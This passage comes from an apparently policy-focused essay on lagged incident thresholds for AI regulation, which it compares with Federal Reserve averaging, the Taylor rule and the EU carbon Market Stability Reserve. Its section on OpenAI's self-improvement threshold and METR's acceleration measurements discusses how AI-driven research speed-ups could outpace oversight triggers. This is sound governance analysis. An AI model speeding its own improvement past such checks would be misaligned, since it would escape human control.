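Harm can also rise all at once, for instance when a developer releases a much more capable model or someone publishes a way around a common safeguard. Suppose serious incidents jump from 4 to 20 a month and stay there. The average over a window of *w* months is then 4 + 16*t*/*w* at *t* months after the jump. It reaches 10 at *t* = 0.375*w*, which is 4.5 months for a twelve-month window and 1.1 months for a three-month one. With the five months of other delays, the stricter requirements take effect 9.5 months after the jump with the longer window and 6.1 months after it with the shorter one.

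In general, the average reaches the threshold after

*t* = *w* × (threshold − old level) ÷ (new level − old level)

so a larger jump triggers the rule sooner. It still does more harm, as the next table shows. Extra incidents are those above the old level of 4 a month.

| New level | Months until average reaches 10, 3-month window | Same, 12-month window | Extra incidents before requirements take effect, 3-month window | Same, 12-month window |
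|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 a month | 2.3 | 9.0 | 58 | 112 |
| 20 a month | 1.1 | 4.5 | 98 | 152 |
| 40 a month | 0.5 | 2.0 | 198 | 252 |

Moving the average from 4 to 10 always takes 6 × *w* extra incidents, which is 18 for the shorter window and 72 for the longer one. A large jump produces them faster. But during the other five months, the number of extra incidents increases in proportion to the size of the jump, from 40 in the first row of the table to 180 in the last.

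A shorter window therefore helps most with moderate jumps. It prevents nearly half of the extra incidents when the rate rises to 12, but only about a fifth when it rises to 40. For the largest jumps, a regulator would gain more from faster reporting and from requirements that companies can apply within days.

### How fast AI is advancing

The best-known measurement of AI growth comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model should complete with a 50% success rate. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed at about half of the software tasks that take an expert two hours.

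The first version of the measurement, released in March 2025, showed the time horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). METR revised the set of tasks in January 2026 and found a doubling time of about 131 days, a little over four months, for models since 2023 alone. METR published another update in November 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months as the doubling time in the earlier chart and reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

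That is why the running example uses four months as its fast case. If incidents doubled every seven months, the pace of the older trend, they would reach 19 a month instead of 30 under the rule with a three-month window.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more in its January set, and had estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The growth rate doesn't change if all the horizons are wrong by the same factor, but it could change if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder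 tasks. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also concluded that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Progress may also be accelerating. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main result was that the company's models had improved on a capability index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found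 most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

A rule with fixed delays would work less well if AI advanced faster. If incidents doubled every two months instead of every four, the total lag would be about the same in months but would span nearly twice as many doublings. With a three-month window, incidents would reach 91 a month before requirements took effect, instead of 30. Forecasts may also give lawmakers little warning of an acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's estimates imply a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied a chance of under 4% that such a speed-up would happen by November.

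### Why harm may grow at a different rate

None of these figures is a doubling time for harm, which depends on how much people use AI and how often something goes wrong. The growth rates of the two add together:

1 ÷ doubling time of harm = 1 ÷ doubling time of use + 1 ÷ doubling time of risk per task

If risk per task is falling, its term is negative and uses the halving time. In the earlier illustration, the number of tasks tripled in a year, doubling every 7.6 months, and the risk per task fell by a third, halving every 20.5 months. Since 1/7.6 − 1/20.5 is about 1/12, incidents doubled in twelve months. The formula does not include capability directly, although capability influences both terms.

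Use can grow much faster than the time horizon. Before June 2026, the AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked fewer total hours than its people did. By mid-August, they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every one that people did, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). That suggests use was doubling in under two months, though AI researchers are not typical users and the pace cannot last indefinitely.

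Risk per task can also jump after an improvement that looks modest on a test. Suppose a break-in takes ten steps and an agent completes each one 80% of the time. It will succeed in about 11% of attempts. If its reliability rises to 90% per step, it will succeed in about 35%, roughly three times as often.

There are also reasons to expect harm to grow more slowly than test scores. Models are easiest to train on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, and their performance on messier work has lagged. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those observed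 at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. OpenAI's observed horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Harms that require long, unsupervised work in unfamiliar conditions may follow Naam's figures more closely than METR's. But a slowly growing horizon wouldn't limit harms that take only minutes, such as making a deepfake.

The doubling time of capability also depends on the scale used to measure it. METR's horizon grows exponentially, but the research group Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year, though both scales cover much the same models. A regulator can't tell from either scale how many more incidents to expect from a given rise.

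A regulator would do better to estimate the doubling time from its own incident counts, but this takes a long time. Suppose the monthly rate doubles from 4 to 8 between one half-year and the next. The expected totals are 24 and 48, a difference of 24. If incidents are clustered, the typical chance error in that difference is about 21, so after a full year officials could not be confident that incidents had risen at all. It is sensible to check whether a proposed rule works under several doubling times, including one of four months or less.

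### OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement

Companies' own commitments also contain thresholds that lag, and some people want to turn those commitments into law. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls for widely mandated "safety bars" that would grow out of such commitments and be enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement is worth examining because it measures speed and is met only if that speed lasts.

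OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) places a model at the "Critical" level if it can fully automate AI research, as shown by either of two indicators. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a model that causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The lower "High" level, which requires only stronger security, applies when a model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would.

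A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that the lagging indicator comes too late. It takes "several months" to mean six and assumes that progress accelerates to five times the normal pace and no further. Six months at that pace would bring 30 months of ordinary progress, which the post puts at roughly three years. The extra six months would be about right if the acceleration took two months, because progress would average three times the normal pace during a steady climb from one to five times.

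The total depends mainly on how long the climb takes and how long the fivefold pace must last:

| Months to climb from normal to fivefold pace | Months required at fivefold pace | Ordinary progress before the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 15 months |
| 0 | 6 | 30 months |
| 2 | 6 | 36 months |
| 12 | 3 | 51 months |
| 12 | 6 | 66 months |

Reading "several" as three months halves the simplest version of the estimate. Assuming a gradual climb instead of a sudden leap raises the estimate by more than this lowers it, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that a gradual climb is more realistic. The post also notes that progress would probably not stop accelerating at exactly five times the normal pace. Three years is therefore a fair estimate and may well be low, although it includes progress that would have happened anyway. Six months at the fivefold pace yields 30 months of progress,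 6 of which would have come without any acceleration.

The framework's wording would allow an earlier trigger. The post describes an acceleration "sustained for several months", but the framework uses the word "sustainably". OpenAI could act once it judges that the pace *can* last for several months, perhaps after only a few weeks, or it could wait until the months had passed. A binding rule would need to specify which reading applies.

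The requirement that the acceleration last works like an averaging window, and the delay it adds does the most harm when AI is accelerating, which is what the requirement is meant to detect. If a capability normally doubles every four months, it goes through one and a half doublings in six months and grows by a factor of 2.8. At five times the pace, it doubles about every 24 days, so in six months it goes through seven and a half doublings and grows by a factor of about 180.

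Some waiting is necessary because measurements are noisy. One objection in the post is that the framework doesn't define a generational improvement or give a way to compare one with another. Epoch AI's index allows a rough comparison. OpenAI released o1 on December 17, 2024 and o3 on April 16, 2025, 120 days later. At five times that pace, the same step would take 24 days, close to the framework's own example of four weeks. On the index, o3 scored 4.4 points higher than o1, with an uncertainty of around 2 points in the difference, so one such step is too small to measure the pace well. But in two months, models would gain about 11 points at the fivefold pace and 2 at the ordinary pace, and that gap is well beyond the uncertainty. On this evidence, two months would be long enough to recognise a fivefold acceleration, provided that OpenAI tested comparable models at the start and the end.

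The baseline also depends on which months are chosen. Epoch AI found that progress on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, so five times the pace of early 2024 is only about 2.6 times the pace later that year. A company that wanted more time could choose the faster months as its baseline.

The post notes that Anthropic used a twofold threshold instead. If the pace had climbed steadily from one to five times normal over twelve months, it would have reached twofold after three months. The remaining nine months would have brought more than 31 months of ordinary progress, about as much as the six-month wait. But it is harder to tell whether a low threshold has been crossed. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR, using figures in the company's private report, calculated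 1.97 from one of its leading indicators, so whether the company had crossed the threshold depended on rounding. METR's later interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would still leave a twofold threshold in dispute, but it is well below five.

The post proposes halting development when an independent body determines that METR's 50% time horizon has passed two months. It stresses independence because self-improvement was the only tracked risk without an outside evaluator in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5. A fixed horizon avoids the wait for sustained acceleration, but it depends on the horizon itself rather than the growth rate, which is the most reliable part of METR's data. If the horizon is off by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, or about 1.2 doublings, the halt could come nearly five months too early or too late with a four-month doubling time.

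OpenAI has shown that it can respond faster when a threshold depends on tests. On August 7, 2026, it found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it restricted work on the model without waiting for confirmation. It confirmed the classification in *Path to Astra* on September 1, 25 days later. The restrictions had an effect within a week. OpenAI reports that the computing power used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by a further 59% that week, but researchers made up for about 85% of the drop by moving computing power to other models. Cutting the lag to a few days therefore did little to slow the company's research as a whole.

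The self-improvement threshold may soon change. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises a version better suited to future models but does not say what will happen to the fivefold test.

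### The Federal Reserve's experiment with averaging

For years the US Federal Reserve had aimed for 2% inflation and usually fallen short. In August 2020 it adopted average inflation targeting, which meant seeking inflation that averaged 2% over time. After a long period below 2%, it would aim for moderately more than 2% for a while. The next month it said it expected to keep interest rates near zero until employment had fully recovered and inflation had reached 2% and was on track to moderately exceed 2% for some time.

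Inflation passed 2% in the spring of 2021 and reached about 4% by June on the Federal Reserve's preferred measure. The Fed first raised rates on March 16, 2022, when consumer prices were already 7.9% higher than a year before. Consumer price inflation peaked at 9.1% that June. In August 2025 the Fed dropped the averaging strategy and went back to aiming for 2% without making up for earlier shortfalls.

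The case against averaging is that low inflation in the past can offset high inflation later. If inflation runs at 1.5% for four years, it can run at 4% in the fifth and the five-year average will still be only 2%. Officials who had promised a moderate overshoot also had a reason to be patient when one appeared, since raising rates early in 2021 would have broken the promise within months of making it.

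But past low inflation had largely stopped justifying a delay well before the Federal Reserve first raised rates in March 2022. Inflation had averaged roughly 1.5% in the decade before the pandemic, so even a five-year average would have been near 2% by mid-2021. In December 2021 the Federal Reserve acknowledged that inflation had exceeded 2% for some time, but said it would still wait for employment to recover. Its officials had also underestimated future inflation. Their median forecast in June 2021 was that inflation would fall back to 2.1% in 2022, and a central bank with no averaging strategy might also have waited if it believed that. The European Central Bank, which had no such strategy, first raised rates in July 2022, although inflation had risen later in the euro area. The Bank of England, which also had none, raised rates in December 2021, only three months before the Federal Reserve.

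Jerome Powell, the Federal Reserve's chair, said when announcing the 2025 revision that the idea of a deliberate, moderate overshoot had proved irrelevant, because the inflation that followed was neither deliberate nor moderate. Powell was defending a strategy he had introduced, but the dates are mostly consistent with his claim. Averaging probably contributed to the delay in the first half of 2021, but the employment condition and the mistaken forecasts better explain the later delay. The strategy was also not an automatic rule. The Federal Reserve never specified a window or a formula, so nobody could have calculated when it required a rate rise.

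The credit for quiet periods does carry over to AI. A twelve-month average that starts at 4 incidents a month reaches 10 only after 72 extra incidents. If the preceding year was unusually quiet, with 2 a month, it takes 96. The cumulative sum test limits this credit because its running total cannot fall below zero, however quiet the preceding months were.

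## Setting how strongly the rule tightens and when it loosens

Lawmakers also have to decide how strong the response should be, whether it comes all at once or gradually, and what ends it. A weak response lets harm keep growing, but a strong response to figures several months old can keep tightening requirements long after the problem has shrunk.

### Steps, ladders and sliding scales

A rule can tighten in a single step, as in the running example, or on a sliding scale, as Skladany describes. A regulator could also use a ladder of several thresholds, each of which adds its own requirements. The Basel multiplier works this way.

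Suppose the strict requirements in the running example cost the industry $12 million a month. With a three-month window, the monthly average reaches 10 at the 30th incident. Under a single step, only the 30th incident adds to the cost, by the full $12 million a month. A ladder with equal rungs at 6, 8 and 10 adds $4 million a month at each of the 18th, 24th and 30th incidents. A sliding scale that starts at 4 and reaches full strictness at 10 spreads the cost over 18 incidents, each adding about $670,000 a month.

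Companies just below a step therefore have a strong reason to prevent the next incident or keep it out of the official count. Companies well below the step have little reason to take extra care, and those above it pay nothing more for further incidents. A sliding scale gives companies the same reason to take care at 5 incidents as at 9. But if twenty companies share the cost equally, each incident costs the company responsible only about $33,000 a month. The regulator could strengthen the incentive by tightening requirements most for the companies whose agents caused the incidents.

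A sliding scale has the drawback of responding to chance. When incidents cluster, the three-month average typically varies by 2.3 even if the underlying rate stays at 4 a month. That is more than a third of the distance from 4 to 10. Companies would face stricter testing one month and lighter testing the next, although the underlying rate had not changed. Starting the scale at 7 would avoid most of these swings. A ladder with widely spaced rungs would also help, and companies could plan for it more easily.

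Some AI requirements are easier to grade than others.

| Requirement | How a regulator could grade it | How quickly it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Yearly, quarterly or monthly | Slowly, because auditors have to hire |
| Testing before release | More hours, more kinds of danger, outside testers | Over weeks or months |
| Access limits | Fewer users, fewer actions per hour, fewer tools for each agent | Within days |
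| Deployment approval | More kinds of system that need approval, or release to 1% of users and then 10% | Within days for a pause, months for a full review |
| Cap on computing power for AI research | A lower percentage | Within days or weeks |

Access limits suit a sliding scale because a company can change a setting and later reverse it. Audits suit a ladder because a company can't hire part of an audit team for one month. A regulator could combine the two by limiting access as soon as the average rises and lifting the limits once better testing is in place. This would shorten the three months that companies in the running example need to apply new requirements.

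### Why a strong response to old data overshoots

In a larger market than the running example, a regulator wants no more than 20 incidents a month, but the count has been steady at 30. Each month the regulator tightens requirements enough to remove a fraction *k* of the excess. (This *k* is unrelated to clustering.) Because of the total lag *L*, each month's tightening is based on the excess from *L* months earlier.

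Suppose *k* is 0.2 and the lag is ten months, as in the running example with a twelve-month window and a four-month doubling time. Once the response starts to take effect, it removes 2 incidents a month, and after five months the count is down to 20. The regulator should stop there, but the tightening now taking effect is based on figures from when the count was 30, so the count keeps falling and reaches 5 in month 15. The same formula then loosens requirements, again based on old figures, and the count climbs to about 41, well above the original 30.

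| Excess removed each month | *kL* | What happens to the count |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.3 | Falls towards 20 without going below it, but takes about a year and a half to reach 25 |
| 10% | 1 | Falls to 15 in month 20, returns to about 22 in month 43, then settles |
| 20% | 2 | Falls to 5 in month 15, reaches about 41 in month 34, and the swings keep growing |

The equation behind the table is

monthly change in the excess = −*k* × (excess *L* months ago)

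The excess dies out only if *kL* is below π/2, or about 1.57. To see why, suppose the excess swings forever at the same size, like cos(ω*t*). Its rate of change is then −ω sin(ω*t*), and the response is −*k* cos(ω*t* − ω*L*). These are equal only if ω equals *k* and ω*L* is π/2, which means the lag is a quarter of a cycle. So *kL* = π/2, and a stronger response makes the swings grow. A similar calculation shows that the excess dies out without swinging only if *kL* is at most 1/e, or about 0.37.

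With a ten-month lag, the regulator can remove at most 15.7% of the excess each month (*k* = 0.157) if the swings are to die out, and at most 3.7% (*k* = 0.037) if there are to be no swings at all. Halving the lag doubles both limits.

The model assumes that the lag never changes, the count has no random variation, harm does not grow by itself, and requirements loosen as readily as they tighten. It also assumes that each month's tightening adds to what came before. A single step happens only once, so it cannot overshoot in this way, but a ladder can if the rule adds a rung every month that the average stays above the threshold. In the running example, a new requirement takes three months to apply, and its effect appears in the count two months later. By then, the regulator would have added about five more rungs. The rule should therefore specify a wait after each rung or subtract the expected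 effect of tightening already ordered. Subtracting it allows a stronger response but requires a good estimate of how much each requirement reduces harm, which a new regulator won't have.

### When harm is also growing

If incidents would otherwise double every *d* months, growth adds a fraction *g* = 0.693/*d* to the count each month, and the equation becomes

monthly change = *g* × count now − *k* × (count *L* months ago − target)

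The response now has a minimum strength as well as a maximum. If *k* is less than *g*, the count grows faster than the regulator can reduce it, and if *k* is too large, the swings grow. A longer lag lowers the maximum, which meets the minimum when the lag reaches *d*/0.693, or 1.44 doubling times. No value of *k* works if the lag is longer than that. The longest workable lag is about 17 months for a twelve-month doubling time and 5.8 months for a four-month one.

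With a four-month doubling time, a three-month window gives the running example a total lag of 6.4 months, which is too long. A one-month window cuts the lag to 5.5 months, which is just short enough, but *k* then has to lie between 0.173 and 0.186, a range far too narrow for a regulator to target.

Even inside that range, the count would stay above the target. It settles at the target multiplied by *k*/(*k* − *g*), because the rule must keep tightening to offset growth and it tightens only while the count exceeds the target. At the top of that range, a regulator aiming for 10 incidents a month would get about 145. With a twelve-month doubling time and a three-month window, *k* can be anywhere from 0.058 to 0.206, and a value of 0.15 would hold the count at about 16.

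These limits apply to responses that are proportional to the latest known excess. A cap on the number of agents in use works differently because it directly stops part of the growth. When harm doubles every few months, one large restriction of that kind is more promising than a long series of small corrections.

### The Taylor rule

Monetary policy also has a minimum strength of response. The economist John Taylor published the interest rate rule that bears his name in 1993. With every quantity in percent, it is

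interest rate = inflation + 2 + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The first 2 is the normal interest rate after subtracting inflation, and the second is the inflation target. With inflation at 2% and no output gap, the recommended rate is 4%. If inflation rises by 1 point to 3%, the recommended rate rises by 1.5 points to 5.5%.

The rate has to rise by more than inflation because borrowing depends largely on the real interest rate, which is the rate minus expected inflation. If people expected the extra point of inflation to last and the central bank raised its rate by only half a point, the real rate would fall by half a point. Borrowing would become cheaper, and the additional spending would push inflation higher.

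Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler estimated in *Monetary Policy Rules and Macroeconomic Stability* (2000) that the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by 0.83 points for each point of expected inflation from 1960 to 1979, when inflation climbed, and by 2.15 points from then until 1996, when it fell. But Orphanides, using the figures officials had at the time, found a strong response to forecast inflation in both periods. He blamed the inflation of the 1970s on officials reacting too strongly to an output gap they had mismeasured. If he is right, a rule that responds strongly to incident counts could fail in the same way when the counts are wrong.

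Interest rate changes take a long time to affect prices. Tomas Havranek and Marek Rusnak, in *Transmission Lags of Monetary Policy* (2013), reviewed 67 studies and found that prices reached their lowest point an average of 29 months after a rate rise. A central bank that kept raising rates until the full effect appeared would raise them much too far. The Federal Reserve moved gradually instead. Clarida and his co-authors estimated that after 1979 it closed only about a fifth of the gap between the actual and desired rate each quarter. Central banks can move gradually because inflation seldom doubles in four months.

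### When to loosen

A rule that tightens and loosens at the same threshold will keep switching. Suppose the threshold is 10, incidents rise by 1 a month under light requirements and fall by 1 a month under strict ones, and ignore averaging. The count passes 10 and reaches 15 before the strict requirements take effect. It then falls back to 10, but discovering and reporting incidents takes another two months, so the strict requirements end when the count is 8. The count then rises again, and the requirements keep changing every seven months.

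If the strict requirements loosen only when the count falls to 6, the count ranges from 4 to 15 instead of 8 to 15. Companies face fewer changes, and the public suffers fewer incidents on average. The drawback is that the strict requirements stay in force for eleven months at a time instead of seven.

Chance is a greater problem for loosening than for tightening, because clustered counts vary more when the rate is high. If the true rate were still 10 a month, with incidents as clustered as before, the three-month average would be 6 or lower in about 26% of months, so requirements that had achieved nothing would probably lapse within about a year. A twelve-month average would fall that low in only about 5% of months. It therefore makes sense to tighten on a short window and loosen on a long one, because a delay in loosening costs companies money but does not let harm grow.

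A minimum period gives the requirements time to show results. In the running example, incidents take two months to be discovered and reported, so a three-month average won't consist entirely of incidents under the new requirements until five months after they take effect. With a twelve-month average, this takes fourteen months.

Even when incidents really fall, the requirements may be the cause, and loosening them can bring the incidents back. Suppose strict requirements cut incidents from 12 a month to 5. The average falls below 6, the requirements lapse, and the count returns to 12. To test whether agents have become safe without the requirements, the regulator could relax one requirement for a random half of companies and compare the two groups. It could also count how often safeguards block a harmful action. If they blocked 200 a month at the start and still block 200, the danger has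 not changed.

The regulator could avoid these problems with a one-way rule, which never loosens automatically. That suits requirements attached to a dangerous ability, which models seldom lose. It is harder to defend for a noisy count, because every false alarm becomes permanent. The running example's three-month rule produces a new false alarm every six or seven years, so a one-way version would probably tighten by chance within its first decade. As a compromise, requirements could expire after two years unless the twelve-month average is still above 6.

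### Europe's carbon market

The European Union's carbon market has an automatic rule with precise thresholds for tightening and loosening. Companies in the market must hand over one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and can save unused allowances for later years. After 2008, recession cut demand for allowances while international credits added to supply, creating a large surplus. The price fell below €10 a tonne from 2012 (Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl, 2021, *An endogenous emissions cap produces a green paradox*). In 2015 EU lawmakers created the Market Stability Reserve, which has operated since 2019 and changes how many allowances governments auction based on the surplus at the end of the previous year.

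| Surplus | Change in auctions over twelve months |
|---|---|
| Above 1,096 million | The reserve withdraws 24% of the surplus |
| 833 to 1,096 million | It withdraws the difference between the surplus and 833 million |
| 400 to 833 million | None |
| Below 400 million | It releases 100 million |

The wide gap between 833 million and 400 million keeps the reserve from switching back and forth between withdrawals and releases. But the reserve responds slowly. The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) puts the surplus on December 31, 2025 at 1,023 million. Companies had until March 31 to report their emissions, the Commission published the result around the start of June, and withdrawals run from September 2026 to August 2027. The withdrawals therefore come 8 to 20 months after the measurement date, with an average delay of 14 months.

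This year the rule withdraws 190 million allowances, the whole excess over 833 million. Spread over twelve months, that is about 8% of the excess a month. With a 14-month lag, *kL* is therefore about 1.2. In the simple model, the surplus would fall below 833 million before settling. The real market is more complicated because companies react to the rule and the supply of new allowances shrinks every year.

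The formula also doesn't subtract withdrawals already under way from the surplus. At the end of 2025 the reserve still had about 184 million allowances to withdraw by August 2026 under the previous year's order. If the Commission had subtracted these first, the new withdrawal would have been about 7 million. Whether that would have been better depends on how quickly one wants the surplus to shrink.

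A falling surplus can easily look like a reason to loosen the rule, even when the rule is causing the fall. The surplus fell by 125 million in 2025, but the reserve took in 270 million that year. If companies had emitted the same amount without the reserve, the surplus would have grown by about 145 million.

#### Smoothing the cliff edge

Under the original design, the percentage applied as soon as the surplus passed 833 million. At a rate of 24%, one extra allowance could trigger a withdrawal of 200 million. The 2023 revision added the intermediate zone to remove this jump. The zone ends at 833 ÷ (1 − 0.24), or 1,096 million, because at that level the amount above 833 million equals 24% of the surplus, and both are 263 million.

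The surplus fell into the new zone for the first time in the figures for 2025, as Carbon Pulse reported in *EU's Market Stability Reserve to withdraw another 190.5 mln allowances from ETS* (2026). A flat 24% would have withdrawn 246 million allowances instead of 190.5 million. Within the zone, each additional allowance in the surplus adds a whole allowance to the withdrawal, compared with about a quarter of one above it. Small errors in the surplus therefore matter more within the zone than above it, but much less than they did at the old threshold, where the withdrawal changed abruptly before the revision.

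Gerlagh and colleagues had warned about such jumps. In their simulation of the earlier rules, the market could start at a price of €21.0, €21.3 or €21.4, each consistent with companies' expectations. This small difference in price corresponded to a difference of nearly 200 million tonnes in total emissions, about as much as the Netherlands emitted in 2019. A large company could also profit by buying enough allowances to push the surplus over the threshold. The researchers recommended continuous rules throughout.

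#### When companies see the rule coming

The first version of the reserve only postponed auctions. Companies knew that the withdrawn allowances would return, and the price stayed low. If companies know that a rule will loosen again, they may wait instead of adapting, which can weaken the tightening. In 2018 lawmakers added a provision to permanently cancel allowances in the reserve above a limit. The price, which had averaged €5.80 from 2013 to mid-2017, was about €20 by the last quarter of 2018. The reserve had not yet withdrawn any allowances, so the price had risen in expectation of the rule's effects.

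Expectations can also work against it. In the simplest version of the model by Gerlagh and colleagues,

total emissions = planned supply − δ × allowances that companies save

where δ is the share of savings that leads to cancellation. Suppose a government announces that it will close coal plants decades from now. Companies expect to need fewer allowances later, so they save fewer today and emit more. If they save 100 fewer and δ is 0.24, the reserve cancels 24 fewer, and total emissions rise by 24 tonnes. The announced closures cannot undo this, because other companies use the allowances that the coal plants no longer need.

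In the detailed simulation, this effect recurs every year. A cut of 1 million tonnes made without warning in 2020 lowered total emissions by 0.97 million tonnes. The same cut announced in 2020 for 2048 or later raised them by 0.86 million tonnes. Gerlagh and colleagues call this a green paradox. They still conclude that cancellation reduces emissions overall, but they object to how it interacts with other climate policies.

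The size of the effect depends on companies having perfect foresight over almost thirty years, which the paper acknowledges is a strong assumption. *Puncturing the Waterbed or the New Green Paradox?* (Schmidt, 2020) also models short-sighted companies. A company that plans five years ahead will not save less today because of a closure in 2048, so the paradox should be weaker in practice. Schmidt also found that, under perfect foresight, policies introduced early reduce total emissions. Bruninx and Ovaere accept the mechanism and warn that announced coal closures may backfire. The exact figures are out of date because the simulation lowered the withdrawal rate to 12% from 2024, while lawmakers have since kept it at 24%.

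One remedy is to cut the supply of allowances when announcing a closure. Germany has voluntarily cancelled 514,000 allowances, according to the Commission's figures. Gerlagh and colleagues also propose linking cancellation to the allowance price, which falls as soon as companies expect lower demand, whether demand drops now or in thirty years.

An AI rule could cause a similar rush. If new agents will need approval once requirements tighten, developers have three months to release them without it, and they can see the change coming even earlier, as the average approaches 10. Applying the requirements to agents already on sale would remove much of the reason to hurry.

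#### The 2026 review

In July 2026 the Commission proposed changing most of the reserve's numbers. ICAP's *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026), from a forum of governments with carbon markets, lists the main changes:

- The withdrawal rate would fall from 24% to 12% in 2028, and the upper threshold from 1,096 million to 947 million, which is 833 ÷ (1 − 0.12).
- Releases would start gradually. Between 400 million and 300 million, the reserve would release the difference between the surplus and 400 million, instead of a fixed 100 million.
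- From 2029 every threshold and the maximum release would shrink by 4% a year, along with the market.

The shrinking thresholds address a problem with fixed ones, which is that a surplus of 833 million becomes a much larger share of the market as the market shrinks. AI use, by contrast, is growing. Raising an AI rule's threshold every year to keep pace would turn a limit on total harm into a limit on harm per use.

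In *Out of balance*, Graichen, Gores and colleagues (2026) judge that the moving thresholds and gradual releases would make the reserve more responsive. But they warn that the lower withdrawal rate, together with a separate proposal to end cancellation, would make the reserve less able to remove surplus allowances. They expect supply to exceed demand substantially between 2031 and 2040. In the simple model, a lower rate reduces the risk of overshooting but leaves a large surplus in place for longer.

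In April, the Commission had proposed ending cancellation because energy prices were high. On October 20, negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agreed to keep cancellation but raise the limit from 400 million allowances to 700 million, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026). Both institutions still have to confirm the deal. The reserve has cancelled more than 3 billion allowances since 2023.

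The EU is also changing the reserve for its second carbon market, which will cover buildings and road transport from 2028. *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that ministers approved a more gradual release of allowances when the surplus falls below 260 million. According to Enerdata, the Council of the EU, which represents member states, wanted to avoid uncertainty from a "threshold effect". For the main market, EU leaders hope to agree on the July proposal by the end of March 2027. In November, *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was weakening the reform.

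## Acting before the harm is measured

A rule that counts incidents can only respond to harm that has already happened. To act sooner, a regulator can forecast incidents, track a leading indicator that changes before incidents do, or start with strict requirements and relax them as evidence of safety accumulates. Each approach will sometimes burden companies and their customers to prevent harm that would never have happened. Forecasts and leading indicators can also miss a real danger, leaving the public to suffer the harm.

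### Forecast triggers

Under a forecast trigger, requirements tighten when officials expect the count to be at the threshold by the time the requirements take effect. In the running example, a nowcast gives the regulator an estimate of the incidents that happened a month ago, and companies need three months to apply new requirements. The forecast therefore has to reach four months past the newest data:

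forecast = latest estimate × 2^(4/*d*)

where *d* is the doubling time in months. If incidents double every four months, the forecast is twice the latest estimate, so requirements should tighten at 5 incidents a month. If they double every twelve months, requirements should tighten at 7.9.

If the doubling time is fixed, acting on a forecast is the same as setting a lower threshold. A forecast is more useful when growth changes, because officials can update it without amending the rule, but they have to get the growth rate right. If they assume a doubling time of four months and it is really twelve, the strict requirements take effect eight months before incidents would have reached 10 a month. If those requirements cost the industry $12 million a month, as assumed earlier, the mistake costs $96 million. If officials instead assume twelve months and the doubling time is really four, incidents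 are already at 16 a month when the requirements take effect, and agents have caused about 34 serious incidents since the rate passed 10 a month.

Forecasting also magnifies noise. If the true rate stays at 4 a month and incidents cluster as before, a single month's count is 5 or more about a third of the time. Averaging the counts over several months would reduce these false alarms but bring back some of the lag. The regulator would do better to estimate the growth rate from other evidence, such as how fast companies are adding agents.

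Central banks have used forecasts in this way since the 1990s. Lars Svensson described this method, called inflation forecast targeting, in a 1997 paper. Because interest rates affect prices slowly, the bank sets its rate so that its inflation forecast for a year or two ahead equals the target. The risk is that the forecast is wrong, as the Federal Reserve's was in 2021. Because the bank makes the forecast it acts on, outsiders can judge its decisions only if it publishes its reasoning.

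### Delhi's smog plan

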